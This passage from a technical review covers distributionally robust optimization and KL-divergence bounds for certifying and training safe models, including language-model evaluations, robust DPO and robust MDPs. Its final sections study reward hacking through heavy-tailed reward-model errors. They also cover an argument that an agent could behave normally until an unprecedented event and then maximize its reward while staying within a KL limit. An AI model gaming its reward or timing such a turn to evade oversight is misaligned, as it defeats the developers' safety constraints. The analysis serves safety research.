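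Giguere tested the KL version on predictions of whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0, based on nine exam scores. The safety rules were three definitions of fairness between the sexes. After training, an adversary reweighted the student population to make each model as unfair as possible, but could not make any student more than 1.2 times as likely as before. This limit keeps the KL divergence to at most ln 1.2, or 0.182 nats, which was the radius given to the algorithm.

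Ordinary Seldonian algorithms returned models that were fair on the training population but frequently unfair after the shift. The extended algorithms returned models that stayed fair under all three definitions, but these models were less accurate, and the algorithms needed more data before they returned any model. Some linear models were both fair after the shift and more accurate, but the extended algorithms did not find them. Giguere attributes this to having too little data to show that models close to the fairness limit were acceptable.

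The choice of KL probably also contributed. If no case can become more than 1.2 times as likely, the probability of a 1% event can rise only to 1.2%, but a KL ball of radius 0.182 allows it to rise to 11.5%. The algorithm therefore protected against much larger changes than the adversary could make, and a test that used the 1.2 limit directly would have rejected fewer good models.

The choice of confidence limit also makes a large difference. Some of Giguere's algorithms use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the same margin however rare the failures are. After 10,000 tests without a failure, it gives p_max = 1.2%. At ρ = 0.05, the bound on the failure rate in deployment is then 6.1%, compared with 1.65% using the Clopper-Pearson limit. In the experiments on demographic shares, the Hoeffding version never returned a model, while a version based on Student's t-test eventually did so consistently.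 However, the t-test relies on an approximation to the distribution of the sample average.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the Seldonian safety test to the fine-tuning of language models. The test uses held-out data to compute an upper confidence limit on the average harmfulness of the candidate model's responses. This data comes from the same collection as the training data, so the test does not account for a shift between training and deployment data.

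### Safety evaluations of language models

Several papers attach confidence limits to language-model safety tests. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives Clopper-Pearson intervals for the probability that a model answers a prompt harmfully. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies the error rate of judges, which are models that decide whether another model's response is safe. The certificate assumes that the judged model, its system prompt and the distribution of user prompts stay the same. Any change that alters the distribution requires a new calculation, so the certificate in effect has a divergence radius of zero.

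*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three requirements for a safety evaluation: enough test cases, test inputs that represent deployment, and robustness that extends beyond the tested inputs. A confidence limit addresses only the number of cases.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) does allow for a shift. It certifies the tool calls of language models separately for each role, and adds the total variation distance between the old and new distributions for that role to the limit on the failure rate. This is simple, but if the developer assumes a KL limit, it can be much looser than using the KL limit directly. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.05 nats implies a total variation distance of at most 0.158. After 10,000 tests without a failure, adding this distance limits the failure rate to almost 16%, whereas the KL calculation limits it to 1.65%.

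Ignoring the shift can push error rates above their targets on new data. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) chose thresholds for structured tasks, such as extracting data from text, on one dataset and applied them to another. The error rate exceeded its target in 14 of 16 transfers. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, exceeded its target in only one of 20 transfers, with an error rate of 15.5% against a target of 15%. Its thresholds had kept the error rate well below the target on the original data, and this margin absorbed most of the shift. The margin was not designed for a shift of any known size, so *CARE* offers no formal guarantee for these transfers and recommends recalibration in each new domain.

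Even a change in the mix of requests can exceed the radii that are practical to certify. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies models that answer only when they are confident enough. In one dataset of requests to a virtual assistant, the share outside the assistant's scope was 6.25% in the evaluation data and 18.18% in the official test data. This difference alone produces a divergence of 0.083 nats. At this radius, certifying a 1% failure rate requires about 3.2 million failure-free tests.

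*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a larger difference between safety-training prompts and evaluation prompts. Kinds of harm under-represented in training made up 14% of the training prompts and 39% of the evaluation prompts, a divergence of 0.19 nats. If deployment differed this much from a test set, using the KL bound to certify a deployment failure rate of at most 1% would need about 145 billion tests without a failure.

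A developer who expects only the mix of prompt categories to change can test each category separately. With ten categories, 528 failure-free tests in each (5,280 in total) show with 95% confidence that every category has a failure rate of at most 1%, so the overall rate is at most 1% for any mix. This assumes that the prompts within each category stay the same and that no new category appears. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) considers such assumptions potentially defensible for a bounded workflow. It argues that for open-ended conversation, specifying a probability distribution over inputs gives no reason to expect future users to follow it.

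## Training a model against the worst case

A developer who expects a shift can allow for it during training. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the training sample. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) instead chooses the model with the lowest worst-case risk.

### The tilted loss and the case weights

Let ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ be the losses of the current model on n training cases. By the dual formula for the worst-case average loss, DRO over a KL ball around the sample minimizes

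α ln( (1/n) Σ exp(ℓᵢ/α) ) + αρ

over both the model's parameters and α > 0. The first term is the tilted loss, which is the entropic risk computed on the sample. Its gradient is a weighted average of the gradients of the individual losses, where case i has the weight

wᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/α) / Σ exp(ℓⱼ/α).

ERM gives every case a weight of 1/n. If four cases have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 2, and α is 1, the last case has 65% of the weight instead of 25%. The divergence of these weights from equal weights is 0.36 nats.

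For a fixed radius ρ, the basic algorithm has four steps.

1. Compute the loss of every training case under the current model.
2. Find α by bisection. For each trial value, compute the weights and their divergence from equal weights, Σ wᵢ ln(n wᵢ). If the divergence is above ρ, raise α, and if it is below ρ, lower α.
3. Hold the weights fixed, compute the weighted average of the gradients, and move the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.
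4. Repeat until the worst-case risk on held-out data stops falling.

Step 3 can ignore the effect of the parameters on the weights because the weights already maximize the weighted loss within the ball, so a small change in them has no first-order effect on that loss. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) uses this result and the same search for α in a version that weights groups of cases. The search adds very little computing time.

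### A fixed penalty or a fixed radius

Many developers choose α in advance and skip step 2. This is simpler, but the radius that corresponds to a given α changes during training. In the earlier example, with losses of 0, 1 and 10, the tilted distribution at α = 5.694 was 0.05 nats from P. If training halves every loss and α stays the same, the divergence falls to 0.007 nats. A fixed α therefore prepares the model for ever smaller shifts as its losses fall. With a fixed radius, α would halve too, and the weights would stay the same.

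Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size*, prefer the fixed radius because training then finds a suitable α automatically. They minimize over α and the model together, and restrict α to an interval to keep the problem well behaved. The developer chooses a small positive number as the lower end. An upper end follows because the formula's value is at least the average loss plus αρ, while the worst-case risk can't exceed the largest loss. For losses between 0 and 1, the best α is therefore at most 1/ρ, or 20 at a radius of 0.05.

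### The bias of small batches

With millions of training cases, computing every loss before each step is too slow. ERM avoids this by using a small random batch, whose average gradient is an unbiased estimate of the full gradient. Computing DRO's weights within each batch, however, gives a biased estimate of the full DRO gradient. For example, the only case in a batch of one always has a weight of 1, so the method reduces to ERM.

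Larger batches reduce the bias without removing it. The logarithm is concave, so the tilted loss of a batch is, on average, below that of the whole sample. In the example with losses of 0, 1 and 10, the tilted loss at α = 5.694 is 0.360. Its average over random batches is

- 0.190 for batches of one,
- 0.314 for batches of 10, and
- 0.354 for batches of 100.

Cases with a loss of 10 account for most of the worst-case risk, but about 90% of the batches of 10 contain none of them. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that the bias is at most a constant divided by the batch size if the quantiles of the loss vary smoothly.

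One remedy is to store and update a separate weight for every training case, which takes a lot of memory and computation when there are millions of them. Qi and colleagues instead keep a running estimate of the average exponential across batches, so small batches are enough. For convex losses, the number of gradient evaluations needed to come within ε of the best objective value grows like 1/ε². They cite 1/ε³ for the method that computes weights within each batch, which also needs batch sizes that grow like 1/ε. Their fastest algorithms compute gradients at two points in each step. For deep learning, Qi and colleagues recommend simpler versions with a slower guaranteed rate.

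Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, change the objective instead. Their weight for a case with loss ℓ, relative to an ordinary weight of 1, is

u / (1 + su), with u = exp((ℓ − a)/α).

Here s is a small number the developer chooses, and a is a number the algorithm learns along with the model. Since a case's weight doesn't depend on the other cases in its batch, the gradient is unbiased for the new objective at any batch size. The weight also can't exceed 1/s. This corresponds to a modified KL divergence that limits the likelihood ratio, much as Hu and Hong suggested for heavy-tailed losses. As s approaches zero, the objective approaches the original one.

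The limit on the weights also prevents numerical overflow. At α = 0.01, a loss of 7.1 produces exp(710), which is too large for a double-precision number. Some developers drop the logarithm from the tilted loss and minimize the average exponential, which the same model minimizes when α is fixed. Gladin and colleagues tried this with a related robust objective on handwritten digits, some of which were mislabeled. Training diverged at a step size of 0.001, whereas their own method worked at 0.01.

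They also trained linear models on 20,640 records of Californian housing. Their method and the batch-weighted method reached similar values of the tilted loss with batches of 1,000, but theirs usually did better with batches of 10 or 100. The best choice of s was 0.001, since 0.1 noticeably changed the objective and 0.00001 slowed training.

### Why robust training can select the same classifier as ERM

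If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, DRO ranks classifiers in the same order as their ordinary error rates. As with rare failures, the worst-case error rate depends only on the ordinary one and rises with it, because a classifier with a higher ordinary rate needs less divergence to reach any given rate above it. Hu and colleagues prove that the ranking is the same for every f-divergence, as long as the better classifier's worst case is below 1, and also when the training sample replaces P. A classifier with the fewest training errors is therefore optimal for both ERM and DRO.

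The ranking no longer separates classifiers only when their worst-case error rates reach 1. For KL, this happens once the ordinary error rate is at least exp(−ρ), which is 61% at a radius of 0.5 and 5% at a radius of 3. At radius 3, classifiers with ordinary error rates of 5% and 50% therefore have the same worst-case error rate, and DRO can't distinguish between them.

Developers can't easily minimize the error rate, so they train on a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−m)). The margin m is positive when the prediction is correct and grows with the model's confidence. DRO on such a loss can change the model, but Hu and colleagues show that it is equivalent to ERM with a steeper loss, which gives more influence to badly misclassified cases. For KL, the steeper loss is proportional to exp(ℓ/α), where ℓ is the original loss. With the logistic loss and α = 1, this is 1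 + exp(−m), which is a constant plus the exponential loss used by the boosting algorithm AdaBoost.

With a sufficiently flexible model and unlimited data, minimizing either the original loss or the steeper one gives a classifier that predicts the most probable class under the training distribution. The robust version is more sensitive to outliers and wrong labels during training. With a restricted model or a finite sample, the two classifiers can differ, but the theory does not imply that the robust one makes fewer errors after a shift. This argument does not apply to regression, where the deployment loss is usually the same as the training loss. In regression, DRO can lower the worst-case risk that the user cares about, although it is still sensitive to outliers.

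The equivalence depends on the adversary being able to pick out individual errors. Suppose 10% of scans come from clinic C. Model A misreads 31% of these and 1% of all others, for an overall error rate of 4%. Model B misreads 5% everywhere. A has the lower worst-case error rate over the KL ball at every radius below ln 20, or about 3 nats. But if only the clinics' shares can change, a shift of 0.1 nats can raise clinic C's share of scans to 25.7%. Model A then misreads 8.7% of scans, while B still misreads 5%.

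Hu and colleagues therefore recommend weighting whole groups, with each group's weight proportional to the exponential of its average loss divided by α. They compared this with ERM and with case-by-case DRO on eight datasets, using linear models, a KL radius of 0.5 and groups defined by the class to predict. Case-by-case DRO had a higher average error rate than ERM on all eight. Group DRO usually lost some ordinary accuracy but did much better in the worst case over the group shares. The error rates on a task of predicting income from census data were as follows:

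| Method | Error rate without a shift | Worst case over group shares |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3% | 30.4% |
| DRO on individual cases | 15.4% | 30.4% |
| DRO on groups | 18.7% | 19.1% |

Group DRO brought no gain on a dataset of satellite images. Its worst-case error rate was 39.6%, against 39.5% for ERM, and its ordinary error rate was higher. The method also depends on the developer's choice of groups.

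### Networks that fit every training case

Reweighting changes a model by trading higher losses on some training cases for lower losses on others. A network large enough to fit every training case doesn't have to make this trade. If all its training losses are zero, every weighted average of them is also zero, so the network is optimal for ERM, for DRO at any radius, and for any weighting of groups.

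Many different networks can fit the same data, and the weights may not affect which one training finds. A linear model with squared loss shows why. Suppose it has more parameters than training cases, and all parameters start at zero. Each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, whatever the weights are. Only one set of parameters of this form fits all the outcomes exactly, so if training reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the same model with or without the weights.

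Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton observed something similar in deep networks in 2019. Giving one class more weight changed the predictions at first, but the effect faded as training continued. A penalty on large parameters restored part of the effect. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues reported soon afterwards that group DRO also failed in large networks with ordinary settings. When they combined it with a much stronger penalty or stopped training early, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks. Both remedies keep the network from fitting every training case, so the hard groups still have a training loss to reweight.

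Later theory supports this explanation. Runtian Zhai and colleagues proved for linear models and very wide networks that a broad class of reweighting methods, including DRO, ends close to the ERM solution, even with mild regularization that leaves the training fit almost perfect. Ke Alexander Wang and colleagues found one exception. Under the logistic loss, which falls exponentially as the margin grows, the weights have no lasting effect on the classifier. But if the loss falls more slowly, like an inverse power of the margin, the weights continue to affect the classifier even when it classifies every training case correctly.

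A low worst-case risk on the training sample is therefore not evidence that a network of this kind is robust. The developer has to compute the worst-case risk on held-out data.

### How much data robust learning needs

Estimating the worst-case risk of a given model is a different task from finding a model whose worst-case risk is close to the lowest in its class. John Duchi and Hongseok Namkoong studied both in 2021 for bounded losses and Cressie-Read divergences of order k above 1, where k = 2 is half the chi-square divergence. With n samples, the error of the estimate shrinks like n^(−1/2) if k is at least 2 and like n^(−1/k*) if k is between 1 and 2, where k* = k/(k − 1). No method can improve on these powers of n in the worst case. Aigner-Horev and colleagues restate the estimation rate for classifiers.

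Their guarantee for learning requires a finite list of models that approximates every model in the class for all inputs at once. Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, point out that some simple classes have no such list. One example is the class of classifiers that answer "yes" inside an interval of the number line and "no" outside it. Any two of them disagree on some input, where one has a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0, so no finite list comes close to all of them. Zhou and Liu's own guarantee covers such cases, but its bound shrinks only like n^(−1/(2k*)), which is n^(−1/4) for chi-square.

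The bounds that Aigner-Horev and colleagues published in August 2026 are much tighter. They apply to the 0-1 loss and any class of finite VC dimension d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way. Suppose first that some classifier in the class makes no errors under P. To find one with a worst-case error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, a learner needs a number of cases proportional to

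max{ 1/ε, ρ^(1/(k−1)) / ε^(k*) } × (d + ln(1/δ)).

If we ignore constants and logarithms, ERM on n cases finds a classifier with an error rate of about d/n. The shift increases this to about ρ^(1/k) × (d/n)^(1/k*). Setting this equal to ε and solving for n gives the second term in the braces. ERM is enough here because it selects the same classifiers as DRO, but it needs more data than it would without the shift, because the shift magnifies any remaining error.

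If every classifier in the class makes some errors, ε is the permitted excess over the lowest worst-case error rate. The terms in the braces become 1/ε² and ρ^(1/(k−1)) / ε^max(k*, 2), and the bounds hold up to logarithmic factors. Sampling error is larger when the best classifier fails often, but the shift magnifies rare errors most, and this magnification determines the rate when k < 2. At k = 2, the best earlier upper bound grew like 1/ε⁴ and the lower bound like 1/ε². The new result shows that 1/ε² is correct, and it agrees with the standard theory as the radius goes to zero.

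The table shows how many times more data it takes to halve the error, at a fixed radius and for small errors.

| Order k | Estimating one model's worst case | Learning, if a perfect classifier exists | Learning otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 2 (chi-square) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1.1 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |

As k approaches 1, the KL case, the exponent k* goes to infinity. The constants in the proofs also grow. One of them, 1 + (2k)^(1/(k−1)), is 5 at k = 2 and about 2,657 at k = 1.1. The results therefore give no bound at k = 1. Aigner-Horev and colleagues leave that case open, and no later paper appears to have settled it. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, from November 2026, treats a different learning problem.

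To keep the worst-case error rate at or below ε, the ordinary error rate must meet a stricter level s, as in a robust chance constraint. For small ε, s is about (ε/e) × exp(−ρ/ε). If a perfect classifier exists, robust learning to accuracy ε is therefore the same as ordinary learning to accuracy s. By the standard theory, this requires a number of training cases proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/s, so the number grows exponentially with 1/ε.

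If no perfect classifier exists, the number of training cases needed lies between multiples of 1/s and 1/s². The lower limit carries over from the previous setting, because a learner that works for every P must also work when a perfect classifier exists. The upper limit holds because the inflated probability is a concave function of p that starts at zero, so raising p by s raises the inflated probability by at most ε, whatever p was. Ordinary learning reaches an extra error of s with about 1/s² training cases. The exact rate within this range is still open.

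For a worst-case error rate of 1% at ρ = 0.1, s is about one in 2,200 under half chi-square and one in 6 million under KL. Most labelled datasets are too small for the KL requirement, even with a simple class of classifiers.

### Preference training of language models

Developers often fine-tune a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labeled with the response that a person or another model preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this without a separate reward model. Its loss for a pair is −ln σ, where σ is the probability that the fine-tuned model implicitly assigns to the recorded preference. DPO computes σ from how much fine-tuning has changed the probabilities of the two responses.

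Users may have different preferences from the people who labelled the data. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, propose KLDPO, which minimizes the worst-case DPO loss over a KL ball around the joint distribution of the prompt, both responses and the label. This ball is separate from the more familiar KL penalty in preference training, which keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original one.

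By the chain rule, changes in prompts and in preferences both count towards the radius. Suppose labellers chose the first response in 80% of pairs of a certain kind, while users would choose it in 50%. If nothing else changes, the divergence is 0.22 nats when all pairs are of this kind and 0.11 nats when half of them are. If the labellers had been unanimous, any disagreement among users would make the divergence infinite.

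The DPO loss is a logistic loss for predicting the label, so the result on steeper losses applies to KLDPO too. If the model gives the first response 90% probability in two pairs, and the label agrees with the model in only one of them, KLDPO with α = 1 gives the pair with the disagreement nine times the weight of the other. This helps if the disagreement comes from a minority whose preferences will be more common in deployment. If it is a labelling mistake, KLDPO amplifies the mistake, and the loss alone doesn't show which case applies.

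Xu and colleagues prove that, with n labelled pairs, the distance between the learned parameters and the best robust parameters shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving the distance would take 16 times as much data. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, improve the rate to n^(−1/2), which would reduce this to four times as much data. They prove it for KLDPO and for their own method, DRO-REBEL, which uses regression to fit the difference in reward between two responses. Both papers assume that the log-probability of a response is linear in a fixed set of features, up to normalization, and that the data cover all the relevant directions. The theorems show how closely training approaches the robust optimum, but not that users' preferences lie inside the ball.

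Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They labelled the training pairs with one reward model and evaluated the results on different reward objectives. Ordinary DPO lost performance when the objectives differed, and KLDPO did consistently better. Sahu and Wells repeated two of these benchmarks, one on the emotional tone of responses and one with several reward objectives, and added a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. DRO-REBEL outperformed both ordinary and earlier robust methods on mixtures of preferences that were absent from training. The theorems on parameter error do not predict these gains in average reward, which were measured under particular shifts, and the Llama models are small by the standards of late 2026.

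## Shifts over many steps, and shifts caused by the model's own policy

A robot or a language-model agent takes many actions in a row, and each action affects the situations it faces next. Its deployment data can differ from its training data because the environment responds differently, which the developer can only guess at beforehand. The data can also differ because the developer has changed the policy, the rule the system uses to choose actions, but the developer can measure and limit that change.

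### Planning when the transitions are uncertain

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines a Markov decision process by its states, actions, rewards, starting distribution and, for every state s and action a, a distribution P(s,a) over the next state. The aim is to find a policy with the highest average total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which serves as an effective horizon and equals 100 at γ = 0.99.

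In the robust version, the transition distribution in deployment can be any Q(s,a) within a KL ball of radius ρ around P(s,a). Let V(s) be the best worst-case total reward from state s onwards, and r(s,a) the immediate reward. They satisfy the robust Bellman equation

V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ × min over Q(s,a) in the ball of E_Q[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the next state. The inner minimum is the problem of the worst-case average loss with −V as the loss, so it equals

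max over α > 0 of { −α ln E_P[exp(−V(s′)/α)] − αρ }.

A planner starts with any guess for V, computes the right side of the Bellman equation for every state, uses the results as the new guess and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 10 with probability 90% and to a state worth 0 with probability 10%. At γ = 0.9 the action is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. With ρ = 0.05, an adversary can raise the probability of the bad state to 20.7%, which lowers the value to 1 + 0.9 × 7.93 ≈ 8.1.

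### A separate KL ball at every step

The planner can treat each state and action separately because the adversary's choice in one place does not restrict its choices elsewhere. Researchers call this rectangularity. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that without any such structure, even finding the worst case for a given policy is NP-hard.

Rectangularity also makes the result more conservative, since the adversary can use the full radius at every step. By the chain rule, a radius of ρ nats per step allows a divergence of up to Hρ nats over a run of H steps. Suppose a robot fails with probability 0.1% at each step, and a failure ends the run. The table gives the probability that the robot fails during the run.

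| Steps | Under P | Worst case, 0.01 nats for the whole run | Worst case, 0.01 nats at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 7.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 14% | 56% |

For 10 steps, the value in the last column is almost as high as the 8.0% that a single budget of 0.1 nats for the whole run would allow.

Changes in the environment often have a common cause. If the roads are wetter in deployment, they are wetter at every bend, but a rectangular set also contains environments that are wet only at the bends where the vehicle drives badly. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) instead uses one KL budget for the whole run. The chain rule splits this budget into the divergence between the mixes of simulator settings, such as wet and dry roads, and the average divergence of the runs within each setting. If the share of runs on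 wet roads rises from 10% to 20% and nothing else changes, the total divergence is 0.044 nats, regardless of the run's length.

A milder form of rectangularity gives the adversary one budget per state, shared by all the actions in that state. According to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026), this typically improves performance, but the best policy may have to choose its actions at random. Suppose a vehicle can take either of two routes, each with a failure probability of 10%. With a separate ball of 0.1 nats for each route, the worst-case failure probability is 25.7% whichever route it takes. If the routes share the 0.1 nats and the vehicle tosses a coin to choose between them, the adversary does the most harm by spending 0.05 nats on each, and the worst case is 20.7%.

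Rectangular sets also fit poorly with statistical estimation. Joint confidence regions for all the transition probabilities are natural uncertainty sets, but *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) points out that they are not rectangular, and that a Bellman-type equation typically fails for such sets. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) gives a fast approximate method for computing a policy's worst case, with an error that grows as the set becomes less rectangular.

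### How many samples robust planning needs

The developer usually has to estimate P from samples. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, from November 2026, assumes a simulator that can sample a next state for any state and action. The learner draws the same number of samples for each state-action pair and solves the robust Bellman equation with the observed frequencies in place of P. The paper studies how many samples the learner needs to find a policy whose worst-case value is within ε of the best.

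Without a shift, the answer for S states and A actions is SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), up to constants and logarithms. Early bounds for KL sets grew exponentially with the effective horizon. The best bound before November 2026 was 1/(p(1 − γ)) times the standard number, where p is the smallest positive transition probability, and it stayed that high even as the radius went to zero. For radii up to 1, the new upper bound multiplies the standard number by

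min{ exp(2ρ/p), 1 + 2√ρ/p, 2/p } + √ρ/(1 − γ).

If ρ is below both p and (1 − γ)², this factor is at most about 8, so robust learning needs about as much data as ordinary learning. The paper also proves that for radii from 1 − γ up to ln(1/p), no method can always succeed with fewer samples than the standard number times

max{ 1, ρe^ρ/(1 − γ), ρ²(1 − γ)/p }.

An earlier result shows that the standard number is a lower limit at smaller radii. The next table gives the factors for γ = 0.99 and p = 0.1% without constants or logarithms, so only their order of magnitude is meaningful.

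| Radius | Earlier upper bound | New upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100,000 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 210 | 1 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 2,100 | 270 |

At ρ = 0.01 it is still unknown whether robust learning needs 200 times as much data as ordinary learning or hardly any more.

Once ρ reaches ln(1/p), which is 6.9 nats in this example, the adversary can make the worst possible next state certain at every step. The learner then only has to discover which next states are possible, which takes about SA/p samples however small ε is.

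A learner without such a simulator has to reach each state by its own actions. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can make learning exponentially hard if some states are much more common in deployment than in training. Small shifts at each step can produce such states. Suppose a robot reaches a certain state only after 50 successful steps in a row, and each step succeeds with probability 80% in training and 95% in deployment. The divergence is 0.09 nats per step. The robot reaches the state in about one training run in 70,000 but one deployment run in 13, so training gives it almost no experience of a state it will often reach in deployment.

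### Limiting the change in the policy

For a language model, the policy is the distribution of responses y to a prompt x. Let π₀ be a policy the developer trusts and π the new one. The developer can estimate the radius, KL(π||π₀), instead of assuming it, by sampling responses from π and averaging ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). If π₀ fails on a fraction p of prompts, then π fails on the same distribution of prompts with at most the inflated failure probability at this radius. If the prompts change too, their divergence adds to the radius.

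Developers commonly fine-tune language models to maximize

average reward − β KL(π||π₀),

where β is the price of one nat in units of reward. The best policy is proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), which is exponential tilting with the reward in place of the loss. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads this as a Bayesian update, in which π₀ is the prior and the reward supplies the evidence. The usual training algorithms only approximate this objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, so the trained policy may differ from the tilted one. The limit on failures still holds, because it applies to any policy with the measured divergence.

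Like a fixed α in robust training, a fixed β does not determine the size of the divergence, so some developers adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target.

### The best of 16 samples

In best-of-n sampling, the trusted model draws n responses, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Many papers state that the resulting policy has a KL divergence of exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n from the trusted model. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has just two equally likely responses, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

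For n = 16 the bound is ln 16 − 15/16, about 1.84 nats. If 0.01% of the trusted model's responses are harmful, the inflated failure probability at 1.84 nats is about 26%. But the user can receive a harmful response only if at least one of the 16 is harmful, which has probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁶ ≈ 0.16%. Even a reward model that always prefers harmful responses cannot exceed this. The KL limit is therefore about 160 times too high.

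The difference comes from the likelihood ratio. Beirami and colleagues give an exact formula for the best-of-n distribution, which implies that no response becomes more than n times as likely. KL is the average logarithm of this ratio, so it does not determine the maximum. If every harmful response becomes 16 times as likely, they contribute just 0.0016 × ln 16 ≈ 0.004 nats. Almost all of the 1.84 nats comes from choosing among ordinary responses. The KL bound must also hold for a policy with the same divergence that concentrates the whole shift on the harmful responses, which could make them 2,600 times as likely.

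KL limits average reward much more closely. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the gain in reward using the divergence and the tails of the reward under the trusted policy. If the reward is normally distributed, a divergence of 1.84 nats allows a gain of at most √(2 × 1.84) ≈ 1.92 standard deviations. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

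Fine-tuning can also limit the likelihood ratio. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the exactly optimal policy makes no response more than exp(1/β) times as likely, which is 7.4 times at β = 0.5. A trained policy that only approximates the optimum may exceed this limit.

### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

A reward model only approximates what the developer wants. Kwa and colleagues write the reward as the true utility plus an error, and ask whether a KL penalty limits the error. Their proof for heavy-tailed errors resembles the earlier one for heavy-tailed losses. Raising the probability that the reward exceeds t to c/t increases the average reward by about c or more, and the divergence this requires approaches zero as t grows.

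Suppose the reward has the 1/t³ tail of the earlier example. If a new policy raises the probability of a reward above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, the average reward can rise by about 15 while the KL divergence from the old policy is only 0.0003 nats. If errors cause the extreme rewards, the average utility hardly changes, because the new policy changes only about one response in 100,000.

Such a policy is not necessarily dangerous, since by Pinsker's inequality a divergence of 0.0003 nats means the probability of any event differs by at most 1.2 percentage points. But the developer can no longer conclude from a high reward and a small divergence that the model has improved.

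Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the utility are light-tailed and independent, and the utility is unbounded above, the average utility grows without limit as the penalty is relaxed. Their tests of two open reward models mostly pointed to light tails. They also searched for token sequences with very high rewards, but those they found were extremely improbable under the base model. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base model and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and the models are old and small by the standards of late 2026.

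Light-tailed error is not enough if the error depends on utility. Suppose the error averages zero at every level of utility but varies only among mediocre responses. Strong selection for reward then favors mediocre responses with large positive errors, and the average utility falls back to that of the base model. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and utility explains why optimizing a reward model too far has reduced quality in experiments. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot account for the success of fine-tuning with imperfect rewards.

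A developer can prevent the heavy-tail problem by capping the reward, which has the same drawback as capping a loss.

### When the base policy only imitates the trusted one

Developers may trust people to avoid certain actions, but they cannot compute the probability that a person would write a given text. During fine-tuning, they therefore measure the divergence from a model that predicts what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that limiting the divergence from this model can fail to prevent actions that the trusted people would avoid.

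KL has no triangle inequality, so two small divergences do not guarantee that a third is small. Suppose people never take a certain action and the predictive model gives it a probability of 0.5%. Then KL(people||model) is −ln 0.995, or 0.005 nats. If a new policy is identical to the model, KL(policy||model) is zero but KL(policy||people) is infinite. Training a predictive model reduces KL(people||model), which can be small even when the model gives a little probability to actions people never take.

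The main theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian predictor that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about people's behaviour. Each extra bit in the shortest program for a hypothesis halves its initial weight. One such hypothesis is that people behave as usual until some event that has never happened before, and from then on maximize the agent's reward. Until that event, it makes the same predictions as the hypothesis that people always behave as usual, so past data cannot lower its weight relative to that hypothesis. If its shortest program is 30 bits longer, its relative weight stays at about 2⁻³⁰. An agent that waits for the event and then maximizes its reward therefore has a divergence of only about 30 × ln 2 ≈ 21 nats from the predictor, however long it continues. More training data help only by making the simplest unprecedented event more complicated, which happens extremely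 slowly.

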